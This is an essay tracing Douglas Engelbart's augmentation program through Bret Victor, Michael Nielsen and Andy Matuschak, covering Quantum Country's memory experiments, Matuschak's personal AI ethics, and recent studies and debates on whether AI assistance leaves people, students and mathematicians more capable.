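# Douglas Engelbart's legacy in tools for thought: Bret Victor, Michael Nielsen and Andy Matuschak

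## Engelbart's program and how later designers adopted it

Douglas Engelbart (1925–2013) was an American engineer who spent most of his career trying to make people better at solving hard problems, partly through computers. The public remembers him mainly for the computer mouse. His group at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research laboratory in California, also built an early system for writing, linking and sharing documents on a screen, which he demonstrated at a conference in 1968. Using computers to make people better at thinking, rather than to do the thinking for them, is called intelligence augmentation (IA).

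A loose movement has since formed around the phrase "tools for thought". A tool for thought is a notation, medium or program, such as writing, algebra or the spreadsheet, that lets people think thoughts they could not have had without it. Three of the movement's best-known figures are Bret Victor, an interface designer who leads the laboratory Dynamicland; Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer; and Andy Matuschak, a designer and researcher. All three look back to Engelbart. Nielsen and Matuschak have also written about the uses and dangers of artificial intelligence.

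### The 1962 report

In 1945 Engelbart read "As We May Think", an article in which the engineer Vannevar Bush imagined the memex, a desk where a scholar could join documents into permanent trails. He started designing computer-based problem-solving systems in 1951. *Augmenting Human Intellect* (Engelbart, 1962), a report for the US Air Force, set out his full program. It defined augmentation as "increasing the capability of a man to approach a complex problem situation", to understand it well enough for his needs and to find solutions. This included finding solutions faster, finding better ones, and solving problems that had seemed insoluble. Engelbart wanted to change a whole way of working rather than offer "isolated clever tricks that help in particular situations".

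Engelbart wanted to improve a system made up of a trained person and three kinds of aid. Artifacts are physical objects, from pencils to computers. Language includes the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols attached to them. Methodology is the procedures and strategies a person uses to solve problems. Engelbart called the combination H-LAM/T, for a human using language, artifacts and methodology in which he is trained. If a person behaved more intelligently with a computer and new methods, Engelbart attributed the extra intelligence to the whole system and did not expect the person's native intelligence to rise. By the same reasoning, anyone who can read a map or use a library is already heavily augmented.

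One of Engelbart's examples shows why he insisted on the whole system. He imagined an electric typewriter that prints an invisible code along with each character. A stylus on a wire can read any line of this print, and the machine then types the line again. The immediate gain is only some saved retyping. But once copying is easy, a writer can put down thoughts in any order in a first draft and quickly compile a reordered one. This makes it practical to follow more complicated trains of thought. A record that is easy to update also makes it worth keeping special files that would once have been too much trouble, and those files permit more complicated procedures. Engelbart described the change as spreading up and down a hierarchy of skills, as higher skills reorganize around the new one and lower abilities that had lain idle become useful. Word processor users will recognize the first few of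 these effects, though Engelbart did not measure any of them.

Engelbart did run one small experiment, in which he made writing harder rather than easier. The linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf had argued that a culture's language limits its view of the world. Engelbart added what he called the Neo-Whorfian hypothesis, that the means people use to handle symbols outside their heads affect both their language and their capacity for intellectual work. To explore it, he tied a pencil to a brick. Writing became slower and less precise, hurried letters came out larger, and the hand tired. He reasoned that a civilization with only brick-sized pencils would have kept different records, calculated less and ended up with different concepts. The experiment supports the claim about slower writing, but the rest is conjecture, for which Engelbart claimed only intuitive support. That conjecture is also the part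 of his report closest to what people now mean by a tool for thought.

### The computer's share of the thinking

Near the start of his report, Engelbart describes an architect designing a building on a computer with a screen three feet across. The architect sketches the building on a hillside, and the computer, which Engelbart nicknamed the "clerk", draws the excavation and shows the building from any angle. It calculates that one window will cause glare on the road between 6 and 6:30 on midsummer mornings. It also combines the future occupants' daily movements to find where the corridors will get crowded. The architect looks at the results of each proposal and adjusts the design.

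Later, in a long fictional demonstration by a practiced user named Joe, the clerk does much more. Joe compares it to an assistant who has no theoretical training but knows all the manuals, carries out every routine step in a long procedure and hands over any step that needs a larger view. When Joe wants a name and definition for a new category, he starts the process and the computer moves into what he calls "the executive seat." It presents him with a series of questions, analyzes his answers and produces the kind of definition he finds hard to improve. By the end the clerk also checks arguments for inconsistency and points out weak statements, though Joe's colleagues still rate it as much less intelligent than any human assistant they would hire.

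In 1962, Engelbart set no fixed limit on how much of the work machines could do, but he assumed that a human would make the key decision in solving a complex problem. The rest of the system's work served to bring that person's understanding to the point where they could make the decision. He did not argue for this assumption, and at the time he hardly needed to, because in none of his examples could the computer solve the whole problem alone. He objected to waiting for smarter machines because, he wrote, useful work could begin with the computers of the day, and better machines would join the augmentation systems later. He also listed artificial intelligence among the fields from which his researchers should borrow.

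A much-repeated anecdote draws a sharper contrast between the two projects. In it, Engelbart listens to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky describe what he would do for machines, then asks what Minsky is going to do for people. The story may portray Engelbart faithfully, but it is poor evidence for what he wrote in 1962.

### Bootstrapping, NLS and the 1968 demonstration

Engelbart planned to have four to six people build tools for their own programming, so that each improvement would help them make the next, an approach known as bootstrapping. He had earlier recommended controlled experiments with trained subjects, but by 1962 he preferred "a quick and rough scaffolding" and expected that real gains would be obvious without careful measurement. If none appeared after a year or so, he thought, the research should then become more scientific. The work produced the oN-Line System, or NLS, which the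 Computer History Museum describes as, in a sense, the one big thing that he and his teams built. The mouse, which the engineer Bill English developed, was an accessory to it. On 9 December 1968 Engelbart operated NLS from a stage in San Francisco over leased links to his laboratory. Invisible Revolution's *68 demo* describes a hall for more than a thousand people, a 20-foot screen and a standing ovation. In one segment, according to the Doug Engelbart Institute, he shared a text display with his colleague Bill Paxton, thirty miles away in Menlo Park, while Paxton's face appeared in a video inset.

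### A phrase and a tribute

The phrase "tools for thought" came from writers other than Engelbart. Kenneth Iverson, who designed the programming language APL, titled his 1979 Turing Award lecture "Notation as a Tool of Thought". He argued that a programming language could help people reason as mathematical notation does, with the advantage that a computer can execute it. The technology writer Howard Rheingold's 1985 book *Tools for Thought* is a history of people who wanted computers to extend the mind, and it includes a chapter on Engelbart. Engelbart had come close to the wording in 1962, when he described a concept as a tool that the mind can grasp and use.

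Engelbart died on 2 July 2013, and Victor published "A few words on Doug Engelbart" the next day. Other writers were sharing it within a week. Victor begins by complaining that technology writers missed the point of Engelbart's work because they saw everything as a technology problem. He argues that Engelbart worked on a human problem, with "technology falling out as part of a solution", a phrase Kohn quotes in *Engelbart and Rules*. Victor compares remembering Engelbart for the mouse to crediting the inventor of writing with the pencil. List Apart's *Douglas Engelbart and the Means to an End* takes up that comparison.

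Many people made a similar point that week. *Remembering Doug Engelbart, 30 January 1925* (Lloyd, 2013) collects obituaries, including one from VentureBeat in which the writer likened the mouse to Henry Ford's steering wheel. Writers usually tried to correct the emphasis on the mouse by listing more of Engelbart's inventions, such as hypertext, windows and video conferencing. Victor then rejected the list as well, using the scene between Engelbart and Paxton.

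Victor argued that viewers of the demonstration film will miss the purpose of Engelbart's system if they match its features to modern ones. They might see Paxton's face and think of Skype, or see the two men working on the same document and think of screen sharing. In a passage copied out by the forum commenter DonHopkins, Victor wrote that it "is not like screen sharing at all", because the screen has two mouse pointers, one for each man. He thought this followed directly from the system's purpose. Engelbart wanted "people working together in a shared intellectual space", and two people at a chalkboard both need to point. Modern screen sharing copies one person's display to another person and keeps the computer's single-user design.

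Victor therefore urged people who want to understand NLS to forget today's computers, go back to 1962 and read Engelbart's intent. *Doug Engelbart, visionary dreamer of the possibilities of collective intelligence* reproduces these lines. Victor considered "What did he build?" the least important question about Engelbart, since it leads to admiration and then to worship, which is no use to anyone. He considered "What world was he trying to create?" the most important, because a person who asks it can begin to create that world. The kottke.org obituary, *Douglas Engelbart, RIP*, began as a list of the things shown in 1968, and its writer then added an update with Victor's plea to remember the vision over the technology.

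Victor's reading fits the 1962 report fairly well, but he overstated one point when he wrote that the vision was collaborative from the beginning. Joe, a fictional character in the report, does describe teams working on one shared structure of argument. He guesses that three such people would be perhaps ten times as effective as three without the computers, though nobody had measured this. But the team scene fills about two pages of more than a hundred and thirty, and the framework's basic unit is a single trained person. Engelbart chose programmers as his first subjects partly because they can solve realistic problems alone. Victor also drew the contrast with screen sharing too sharply. Engelbart's group later offered a "Shared-Screen Telephone" option for remote work, in which two users talked by phone while sharing the same controls and display, which sounds much like what people do now.

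### Dynamicland

On his home page, Victor says he intends "to invent a humane medium" in which the next century's thinkers will understand and create systems. He lists Dynamicland, where he has worked since 2014, as the place he is doing this. Dynamicland is a laboratory for computing in shared physical space. Cameras and projectors turn sheets of paper and other objects on a table into running programs, so several people can work on them by hand without sharing a single pointer. tinkererthinker's *Dynamicland, seeing spaces, and design studio* connects the complaint about single-user computers in Victor's tribute to Engelbart with his later interest in workshops and kitchens, where several people use the same tools at once.

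In *Bootstrapping Research & Dynamicland*, a talk at the payments company Stripe, Victor (2019) openly claimed this inheritance, placing his group in a thread of research going back sixty years and presenting the laboratory as the continuation of an "almost-extinct tradition". He wanted his audience, who knew how companies develop products, to see that this was a different activity. In a passage transcribed in the public notes *Bret Victor*, he told them that a bootstrapping laboratory aims to make itself better at inventing, rather than to invent things. The researchers live in a little world they build for themselves, with tools and habits unlike those outside.

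That is recognizably Engelbart's loop, but it is only half of his plan. In 1962 he wanted to split the work after the first gains. One group would keep improving the researchers' own tools, while another would turn the results into systems for people with practical problems, starting with a general version as soon as possible. Victor kept the first group's job and gave the second's much less prominence, at least in how he described the laboratory's purpose, because a product must suit the world as it is and he wants to change the underlying medium. As a result, outsiders have little evidence for judging whether the tools make people more capable. Engelbart's own test does not help them, because it relies on the improvement being plain to those inside the project.

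### Engelbart's verdict, and the spread of the label

Engelbart did not think that the computer industry had carried out his program. Asked in 2010 how much of it people had implemented, he half-jokingly answered 3.6 percent, according to Knowledge Federation's *The Incredible History of Doug Engelbart*. Another account gives 2.8 percent, so the exact figure is uncertain. Karabeg, in *Doug Engelbart's Unfinished Revolution*, built the opening riddle of a university seminar on the missing 96.4 percent. According to the journalist Jon Udell's summary of a 2004 talk, which Lloyd quotes, Engelbart regarded the standard graphical interface, the same for every user, as a tragic outcome that had crippled the effort to augment people. This view is consistent with his 1962 report, in which he expected users to train for their tools and to program them. The Computer History Museum similarly judges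 that the world has "climbed only the first rung of the ladder" in developing tools for navigating knowledge and working together.

From about 2020, "tools for thought" became a common label for note-taking apps such as Roam Research and Obsidian, which let a user link notes to one another and see which notes link back. Joe, the fictional user in Engelbart's 1962 report, works in a similar way. He links each statement in an argument to the statements it rests on, then follows the links backward to find what depends on a given statement. His links record why one statement supports another, whereas a link in a note-taking app usually records only that two notes are related. Most of these apps also serve one person working alone with a private collection, a design Victor had complained about.

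Matuschak and Nielsen work in this tradition and admire its founders, but they warned in their 2019 essay *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?* that veneration of the pioneers can become unhealthy. Victor had given a similar warning in 2013, though his widely quoted tribute to Engelbart has probably encouraged such veneration.

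## Matuschak and Nielsen on memory, learning and the limits of using AI

Before he wrote the 2019 essay with Nielsen, Matuschak had helped build the iPhone's operating system at Apple and led research and development at the online school Khan Academy. Matuschak and Nielsen (2019) mostly ask why computers have changed human thinking so much less than language and writing did, and describe a website they built to help readers remember what they read. They discuss AI in only a few paragraphs.

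### Why so few people build tools for thought

Matuschak and Nielsen argue that many tools for thought are public goods, expensive to invent and cheap to copy. Adobe invested heavily in its drawing program, Illustrator. Sketch then copied many of Illustrator's best features and took some of Adobe's market, and Figma later did the same to both companies. Neither Sketch nor Figma had a comparable research budget. A company that expects to be copied will spend less on new interfaces than they are worth to society. The problem is worse for the most basic tools, such as number systems, because nobody can own them. Rivals also copy video game studios' interface ideas, but most games earn their money in the first few months, before the copying does much harm. Toolmakers can't rely on early sales in the same way, because people need years to master a good tool for thought.

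Matuschak and Nielsen think more money would not be enough, because ordinary product design does not go deep enough into a subject. They imagine a designer in ancient Rome whose client, a tax collector, wants to tabulate taxes faster. By interviewing mathematicians and watching people calculate, the designer could probably improve Roman numerals a good deal, but would not come up with Hindu-Arabic numerals, in which a digit's value depends on its position. Someone adding 72 and 83 uses the fact that 2 + 3 = 5, and can use it again to add 27 and 38, where the 2 and 3 stand for tens. This works because of mathematical facts about addition, so the inventor of these numerals had to make a mathematical discovery and a design at the same time.

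Matuschak and Nielsen want a process they call "insight through making", in which building a tool leads to new knowledge of the subject and that knowledge then improves the tool. The knowledge should be new to humanity as well as to the toolmaker. In *Tools for thought*, Matuschak (2021) gives the example of Piotr Wozniak, who based the flashcard program SuperMemo on nineteenth-century findings about forgetting. Wozniak's experience with SuperMemo led him to his own theories of forgetting, which he used to improve the program.

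Matuschak and Nielsen also think good tools come mostly from people doing original work on serious problems. They are suspicious of Logo, the programming language that Seymour Papert helped create so that children could explore mathematics, because they know of no professional mathematician who uses it in research. Engelbart's bootstrapping also made toolmakers use their own tools, but the serious problem his first users worked on was building more tools. Matuschak and Nielsen want the problem to come from outside toolmaking. Their own site only partly meets this standard. Nielsen had done research in quantum computing, and the site's first essay helped him with a question he cared about, whether aliens would have computers and, if so, what kind. But they concede that they wrote it mainly to try out the medium.

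Mark Bernstein, who develops the note-taking program Tinderbox, thinks the essay aims too high. In a reply with the same title, *How can we develop transformative tools for thought?*, he calls "as transformative as language" the wrong standard, which not even Engelbart claimed to meet. He argues that a tool that powerful would carry people past the singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over the course of events, and that they might not like what they found there. He suggests aiming for tools as transformative as bookkeeping or library shelving. He also lists researchers the essay leaves out, including the hypertext pioneer Ted Nelson and himself.

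Bernstein has a point, partly because Matuschak and Nielsen use two standards. They begin by measuring computers against language and writing, but by the end they count Photoshop and the drafting program AutoCAD as transformative. Bookkeeping easily meets the second standard, which is also more useful because people can tell within a few years whether a new tool meets it.

### "Why don't you work on AGI?"

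People often asked Matuschak and Nielsen why they did not work on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities, or on brain-computer interfaces, which connect the brain directly to a machine. Nielsen had written a book about AI before he chose tools for thought. Their first answer was that AGI is a fairly definite goal, and technology companies are good at pursuing goals. But language and writing, among humanity's greatest breakthroughs, seem to have come out of open-ended exploration. They see the same pattern in the computer, which emerged from Alan Turing's and Alonzo Church's work on what mathematics can prove.

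Matuschak and Nielsen thought it plausible that work on tools for thought would matter more than work on AGI or brain-computer interfaces "over the next few decades". They were nearly certain that an extra person or dollar would do much more good in their field, because the other two were already fashionable and well funded. In the longer term, they expected the three fields to merge or feed into one another, and cited a 2017 essay in which Nielsen and the designer Shan Carter had proposed using AI to discover new tools for thought.

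The history shows that exploration can produce breakthroughs, but it isn't evidence that people pursuing AGI will fail. The forecast has decades left to run, but so far it looks wrong, and some of the evidence comes from Matuschak. In *Ethics of AI-based invention*, Matuschak (2023) wrote that the language model GPT-4 "truly shocked" him and that he kept underestimating the pace of AI research even after allowing for his past underestimates. In *Apps and programming*, Matuschak (2026) reported that by March 2026 he was building software perhaps ten times as fast with AI coding agents. None of the new media that he and Nielsen sketched in 2019 has had an effect of that size. The claim about extra effort holds up better, though "nearly certain" was too strong. The public-goods argument explains why a promising field might lack money, but it can't show that more money would lead to discoveries.

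### Quantum Country

Their website, Quantum Country, introduces quantum computing and quantum mechanics. It is their prototype of a mnemonic medium, a text with built-in review questions that come back at growing intervals. When Nielsen taught these subjects, he noticed that students who thought they were stuck on a deep idea were often stuck on basic notation. He compares them to people trying to write a French sonnet when they know only 200 words of French.

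The first essay contains 112 questions. For each one, the reader tries to recall the answer, checks it and marks whether they remembered it. In the 2019 version, a reader who remembered an answer while reading saw the question again after five days, then two weeks, then a month. After five successful reviews, the interval was four months. If the reader forgot, the interval dropped back one step, for example from two weeks to five days. Earlier flashcard programs also used growing intervals, but their users often had to write their own questions, and writing good ones takes skill. In the essay, an expert has written the questions and placed them inside an explanation.

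Reading the essay took about four hours. Reviewing every question six times typically took about 95 minutes in total, and readers who had done so averaged 54 days of "demonstrated retention" per question. Matuschak and Nielsen define this as the longest gap between a successful review and the review before it. The figure rose steeply with each round, and they described the returns on effort as exponential.

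Some of that curve comes from the schedule. A reader can't demonstrate two months of memory until the software has left a two-month gap between reviews. Matuschak and Nielsen raised this possibility in 2019. Matuschak later wrote in *Plots of demonstrated retention exaggerate exponential benefit of practice* that he feared the plots were misleading, since many readers could probably have gone much longer before their first review. He still believed that a little extra practice brings a disproportionate gain.

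Matuschak and Nielsen also ran a small comparison on eight of the questions to find out what review adds. They withheld reviews of those questions from 25 users for two weeks, and the share of correct answers went from 91% to 87%. Another 16 users reviewed as usual and went from 89% to 96%. The final scores differ by more than their margins of error (plus or minus 5 points and 3 points), but the drop from 91% to 87% could be chance. The margins are also probably too narrow, because they treat every answer as independent even though each person gave several. Both groups kept reviewing the other questions, which overlapped with these eight and may have hidden some forgetting.

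In his talk *How Might We Learn?*, Matuschak (2024) reported a clearer test. He removed nine questions from the first chapter for some readers and added them to their practice sessions a month later. Most of these readers missed the three hardest questions, about 30% missed the middle three, and about 15% missed the easiest three. A second group practiced the nine questions while reading, retried any they had missed the next day, and did noticeably better a month later. A third group had one more round a week after reading, and at least 90% of them answered each question correctly. At about six seconds a question, that extra round took less than a minute. It also helped the quarter of readers who had missed the most questions on first reading. Among them, those without practice missed two thirds of the nine questions after a month, while those with the extra round did quite well.

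This is good evidence that brief, well-timed practice helps people answer the same questions later. It is weaker evidence about forgetting, because Matuschak did not test the unpracticed readers as they finished the chapter, and some may never have learned the answers. In a 2020 experiment that also withheld nine questions, the median reader without practice got five right after five days and six after a month. Matuschak concluded in *Accuracy rates for withheld Quantum Country questions were roughly equal* that he seemed not to have measured any forgetting.

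The readers also chose to study quantum computing in their own time, and students made to take a course might behave quite differently. The long-term figures come from readers who kept going, and far fewer people finished their reviews when Matuschak lengthened the first interval, according to the index in *Andyʼs working notes*. Readers also grade themselves, and Matuschak worries in *Quantum Country’s high recall accuracy rates may mask forgetting because of cuing* that the wording of a familiar question can prompt an answer they would not find on their own.

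A reader can recall what a symbol means without understanding quantum mechanics or being able to use it. Matuschak and Nielsen argue that mastery of details makes understanding possible, and they cite studies of chess masters, who recognize tens of thousands of patterns of pieces. They also quote grateful users, including one who expected to be lost ten minutes into a technical seminar but followed it for 40 or 45. But they did not test whether Quantum Country's readers solve problems better than people who spend the same 95 minutes on exercises. In *Log*, his record of the data, Matuschak reminds himself that recall rates are "a misleading proxy" for what the medium is meant to achieve.

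### Sam and the chatbot tutor

By 2024 Matuschak was listing faults in his own daily practice with such systems. He sometimes recognized the text of a question and gave the answer without thinking. The questions stayed the same for years and had little to do with what he was working on. In his talk that year he connected these faults to an old dispute in education. One camp wants people to learn by taking part in real projects, which motivates them but often leaves them lost. The other wants explicit instruction and practice, which helps people remember more but tends to make learning feel purposeless. Matuschak wanted to combine the two and had been stuck for years on how to do it. He said, with some embarrassment, that AI had finally helped him make some progress.

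His example is Sam, a bored software engineer who is fascinated by brain-computer interfaces but can't follow the research papers. With Sam's permission, an AI running on Sam's computer reads old coursework, work projects and browsing history. It helps Sam choose a first project, writing an open-source version of the unpublished code behind one paper's data analysis. While Sam programs, the AI has access to the paper, the code and the dataset's documentation, and it explains a puzzling setting by opening the documentation at the relevant line. When Sam has to reduce the number of samples in a signal, the AI makes an interactive figure with Sam's own data that shows peaks disappearing as the sampling rate falls.

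Then Sam reaches a kind of signal filter that can't be explained in short chat answers. Sam could paste in the AI's code without understanding it. Carter and Nielsen's name for this is cognitive outsourcing, handing a problem to a machine and taking back the answer with one's own thinking unchanged. In Matuschak's story, the AI instead suggests a thousand-page textbook and marks a 25-page route through it for readers who only want to know what the filters do and why. It marks longer routes for those who want to learn the mathematics or build the filters. Later it asks Sam review questions about the project, changing and deepening them each time. It also points Sam to a local meetup, where Sam meets a scientist in the field.

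Matuschak draws four design principles from the story:

- Bring guidance into the real project.
- When separate study is necessary, tie it to the project's aims.
- Help people find a manageable way into a new field and a community to join.
- Make sure that study works, with practice that varies and deepens over time.

Sam is fictional, like Joe, the user in Engelbart's 1962 report, and both examples are weak evidence for that reason. Matuschak presented early concepts, and nobody had measured whether a real person would learn more this way.

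Matuschak contrasted the design with chatbot tutors, which he gave "two cheers". They answer unusual questions well if the user can state them clearly, and they often get people unstuck on routine tasks. But he said that chatbot tutors, as most people imagine them, would teach a fixed list of things the student ought to know, regardless of what the student wants to do. They can't see or touch the student's work, and they keep no memory of the student between sessions. They also can't offer the example of an adult who cares about ideas, which Matuschak thought was what made Aristotle valuable to Alexander the Great. Better software can give a chatbot memory and a view of the screen, as Matuschak expected, but the complaint about purpose is harder to fix with software because it concerns who decides what is worth learning. His main moral worry about AI in education was that people would use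 it to find whatever is wrong with children and fill them with what is supposedly good for them.

### What Matuschak will and won't do with AI

A year before that talk, Matuschak had worked out which uses of AI he could accept. In the working note *What is my personal moral responsibility with respect to AI risk?*, Matuschak (2023) said that he wanted to see AGI in his lifetime, but built more slowly or more carefully. Cheating in schools and the use of copyrighted training data did not worry him much, because he thought society could absorb them. His 2023 essay on ethics lists harms that did worry him, including mass unemployment, cyberattacks, concentrated power, accidents with autonomous systems and misaligned superintelligence. He already felt unable to work on making models more capable, but GPT-4 had given him ideas for new reading software, and he wanted to know whether he could ethically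 build it.

A friend told Matuschak that he was not important enough to make a difference. Matuschak agreed that his direct effect was small, but thought his indirect effect could matter because young designers copy him and investors follow fashions. He also relies on other people to turn his research into products, and he does not expect a startup to adopt his ethics. He then asked what would happen if everyone built whatever seemed beneficial in a low-risk field, and concluded that jobs could disappear at an unprecedented rate. So he would not work on self-driving cars, despite the deaths they might prevent, until there was a better plan for drivers who lost their jobs, such as pensions funded by a tax on the gains.

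He trusts no single moral system and took something from several. From Christianity he took attention to particular people, especially the least fortunate. Buddhist ideas helped him notice when he wanted to build something for the sake of approval. The philosopher John Dewey persuaded him that people affected by a decision should have a say in it. He ended with five tentative commitments:

- to publish or deploy an AI-based system only if he thinks it likely to bring significant social benefit;
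- not to promote other people's AI systems uncritically on social networks;
- not to work on AI systems that are likely to displace jobs directly, that people could directly use as weapons or that could cause disastrous accidents;
- to collect a public list of personal stories about AI's effects;
- to try some form of public participation in the release of his first AI-related project.

He also resolved to avoid hype and to give up AI work altogether if he came to believe that it was corrupting him.

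These rules bind only Matuschak, and he judges for himself whether he keeps them. Other people can use his ideas without following the rules, as he partly admits when he writes about copycats. Sam's assistant reads everything that appears on Sam's screen, and Matuschak made that tolerable by having it run on Sam's own machine and ask permission. A company that copied the design could drop both conditions.

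Patrons had funded Matuschak's independent research since 2019. According to the biography on his *Tools for thought* page, as of late 2025 he is on "para-academic leave", helping to make Pico, "a conservatory for human attention". He has also become a heavy user of coding agents. In his March 2026 talk at MIT, he showed extensions to the note-taking app Obsidian that he had given up on building by hand and that agents had written for him. One finds the passages in a book that he has mentioned aloud while reading outdoors. Two designers he worked with in 2025 needed him to program their ideas at first, but by the end of the year they were building prototypes themselves. He dismissed the prediction that computer science students are finished. This is a change of tone from 2023, though using agents does not break his rule against building systems that displace jobs.

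In the talk he borrowed Engelbart's experiment with the pencil and the brick, saying that people who read on screens still have bricks strapped to their pencils. He also reported that a day of working with AI agents leaves his attention scattered and that he never reaches flow. He and his collaborators had all caught themselves trading messages with an agent to avoid thinking carefully about a problem.

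## Later arguments for augmentation, tested against experiments and stronger AI

### Centaurs and provocations

In 1998, a year after losing to IBM's Deep Blue, the chess champion Garry Kasparov played a match in which both he and his opponent could consult a computer. A human and a machine playing together came to be called a centaur. In *How To Become A Centaur* (2018), the designer Nicky Case made this pairing a model for using AI in general. Case's best evidence was a 2005 online tournament that allowed any mix of people and machines. Two amateurs with three ordinary computers won it, ahead of grandmasters who also had computers. Case, who traces the idea back to Engelbart, concluded that machines are best at choosing answers and people at choosing questions, and that most of the difficulty is in getting them to work together.

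Sarkar (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Tool for Thought*, is more worried about what AI does to the person using it. Sarkar works on the Tools for Thought team at Microsoft Research in Cambridge, England. His talk begins with an office worker who has AI summarize the inbox, draft the replies, write the report and analyze the data, and who becomes "a professional validator of a robot's opinions." Carter and Nielsen would call this cognitive outsourcing. Sarkar wants AI to challenge people instead.

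Sarkar demonstrated a prototype with a fictional user, Clara, whose company sells bottled drinks. She has to write a proposal in response to an industry report on sustainable packaging. The software shows her a short version of each section, which she can adjust to bring out what the report says about consumers. She reads the sections that matter in full, highlighting and taking notes. The AI places "provocations" beside the text. These are brief criticisms, counterarguments or overlooked opportunities. Clara builds an outline by hand, with links back to the documents, and the AI turns it into a draft. She can lengthen a paragraph by resizing it or compare a practical tone with an inspirational one. At some points she writes the text herself, and the AI raises objections instead of completing her sentences. The software has no chat box. Sarkar counts it as a success when Clara reads a provocation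 and decides to ignore it, since she had to understand her argument well enough to decide.

Sarkar said in his talk that tools like this can restore critical thinking and reverse a loss of creativity. The notes to the talk are more cautious. In the experiment he cites on creativity, provocations raised the median diversity of people's results, but the difference was not statistically significant. On memory, he cites a study that had not yet been published. His evidence that AI reduces critical thinking comes partly from a survey in which workers estimated their own effort.

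His employer, Microsoft, also has a stake in the argument. It sells AI assistants under the name Copilot, and they do much of what the office worker in his opening example uses AI for. Microsoft has the same stake in *Extending Human Intelligence Through AI* (2026), a Microsoft Research post by Ken Archer and the philosopher Harald Wiltsche. They argue that language contains structures of human understanding, built up from experience of a world of stable objects, and that AI models learn and extend those structures. On this view, AI depends on human intelligence and so can't replace it. They also hold that AI systems lack the contact with the world that lets people "generate genuinely new conceptual relations", and that better engineering will not remove this limit.

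### Whether AI help leaves people more capable

For *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Bastani and colleagues ran a field experiment with nearly a thousand high school students in Turkey. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practiced problems, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, some classes used an ordinary GPT-4 chat window, others used a GPT-4 tutor, and a third group had only their books and notes. The researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and told it to give hints but withhold the answer.

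The chat window raised practice scores by 48% over the group without AI, and the tutor raised them by 127%. On the exam, students who had practiced with the chat window scored 17% lower than the group without AI, and students who had used the tutor did about as well as that group.

So the design of the tool mattered a great deal, though in this experiment a good design only prevented harm. Students who used the tutor more than doubled their practice scores but learned no more than classmates with a textbook. The plain chat window also often gave wrong answers, whereas the tutor had access to the correct ones, so we can't tell from the experiment how much of the difference between the two tools came from withholding answers.

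A trial at Harvard had a better result. Kestin and colleagues (2025), in *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning*, had 194 physics students learn one topic in a well-taught class and another at home with an AI tutor, which took them through each problem step by step. The median gain with the tutor was more than twice the gain in class. This is the strongest of these results for augmentation, but the students were tested straight after each lesson and not a month later. Matuschak's experiments with Quantum Country suggest that a longer delay would matter.

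The evidence on working adults is less encouraging. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers, most of them early in their careers, to complete two short tasks with a Python library they had never used. Half had an AI assistant. On a quiz right afterwards, the programmers with AI averaged 50% and the others 67%. Those with AI finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but that difference may be due to chance. Anthropic, which supported the research, sells a coding assistant and so had a commercial interest in the opposite result.

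The AI group's scores varied greatly with how people used the assistant. Programmers who let it write everything, or kept pasting in errors for it to fix, mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it about concepts, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, averaged 65% or more. This seems to support Sarkar's approach, but the programmers chose their own way of working, so those who asked good questions may have been the ones who would have learned most anyway. An experiment would have to assign the habits at random to settle this.

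Engelbart might have objected to all three tests, because he judged the whole system rather than the person alone. By that standard, taking the computer away before the exam removes part of what should be tested. But whether a tool has made its user more capable is a separate question, and answering it requires testing the user without the tool. The programming trial suggests that the two standards are connected, because the AI group did worst on questions about finding errors in code. People need that skill to supervise an AI programmer, so if they lose it, the combined system can eventually perform worse too.

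### Person and machine against machine alone

A person who learns nothing might still contribute something the machine lacks. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination beat people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a fairly large gain, but did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone.

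The average combines gains and losses, depending on whether people or the AI did better alone. Working together improved on people's solo results by 0.46 standard deviations where people were better, but fell short of the AI's solo results by 0.54 where the AI was better. The likely reason is that people who are weaker at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule the AI. Collaboration went somewhat better on tasks that involved making something, such as writing text, than on tasks that involved choosing between options. However, only about a tenth of the results came from tasks of the first kind, and their average gain could be due to chance.

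These experiments date from 2020 to mid-2023 and used far weaker AI than today's, so their exact figures shouldn't be applied to current systems. The split is more worrying for Case's centaurs, because if it holds, every improvement in AI moves more tasks to the side where adding a person makes the result worse. This has already happened in chess, where engines are now so much stronger than any player that a human partner can add almost nothing to the choice of a move.

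Sarkar addressed this possibility at the end of his talk. Asked why anyone should protect human thought if AI comes to think better, he answered that people may have strengths nobody has noticed yet, and that thinking well is essential to human agency and flourishing. Only the first reason is about performance, and it is a hope. The second would hold whatever a meta-analysis found, but it gives an employer no reason to keep a person involved.

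### When AI solves the research problem

Mathematicians had to face this question in September 2026, when Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honors in mathematics, published a declaration in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major open problems but objected to companies using those problems as a benchmark. Solving problems, they wrote, "is only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Solving a famous problem used to be a good proxy because it required new ideas, which other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify until the ideas reached textbooks. Supervisors also give students problems mainly to develop their skills. The medalists feared that if many answers were announced rapidly, getting a result would no longer go together with understanding it.

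The mathematician Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medalist, agreed with much of this but did not sign. In *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, Gowers (2026) recalls trying to prove Fermat's Last Theorem at about the age of 11. He failed, but while listing the differences between successive cubes he found a pattern that he later met again in lessons, which he understood much better as a result. He objected that some mathematicians want understanding in order to solve problems, rather than the reverse, and he did not want to tell them that their temperament was wrong. If he is right, AI takes away what many mathematicians wanted to do, and offering them understanding instead only partly makes up for the loss.

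Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, expects the medalists' objections to become less convincing over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he points out that mathematicians have changed their minds before about what counts as understanding, when they accepted computer-assisted proofs and a classification of finite simple groups too long for any one person to absorb fully. He thinks it may take "a village of mathematicians" to interpret what an AI produces.

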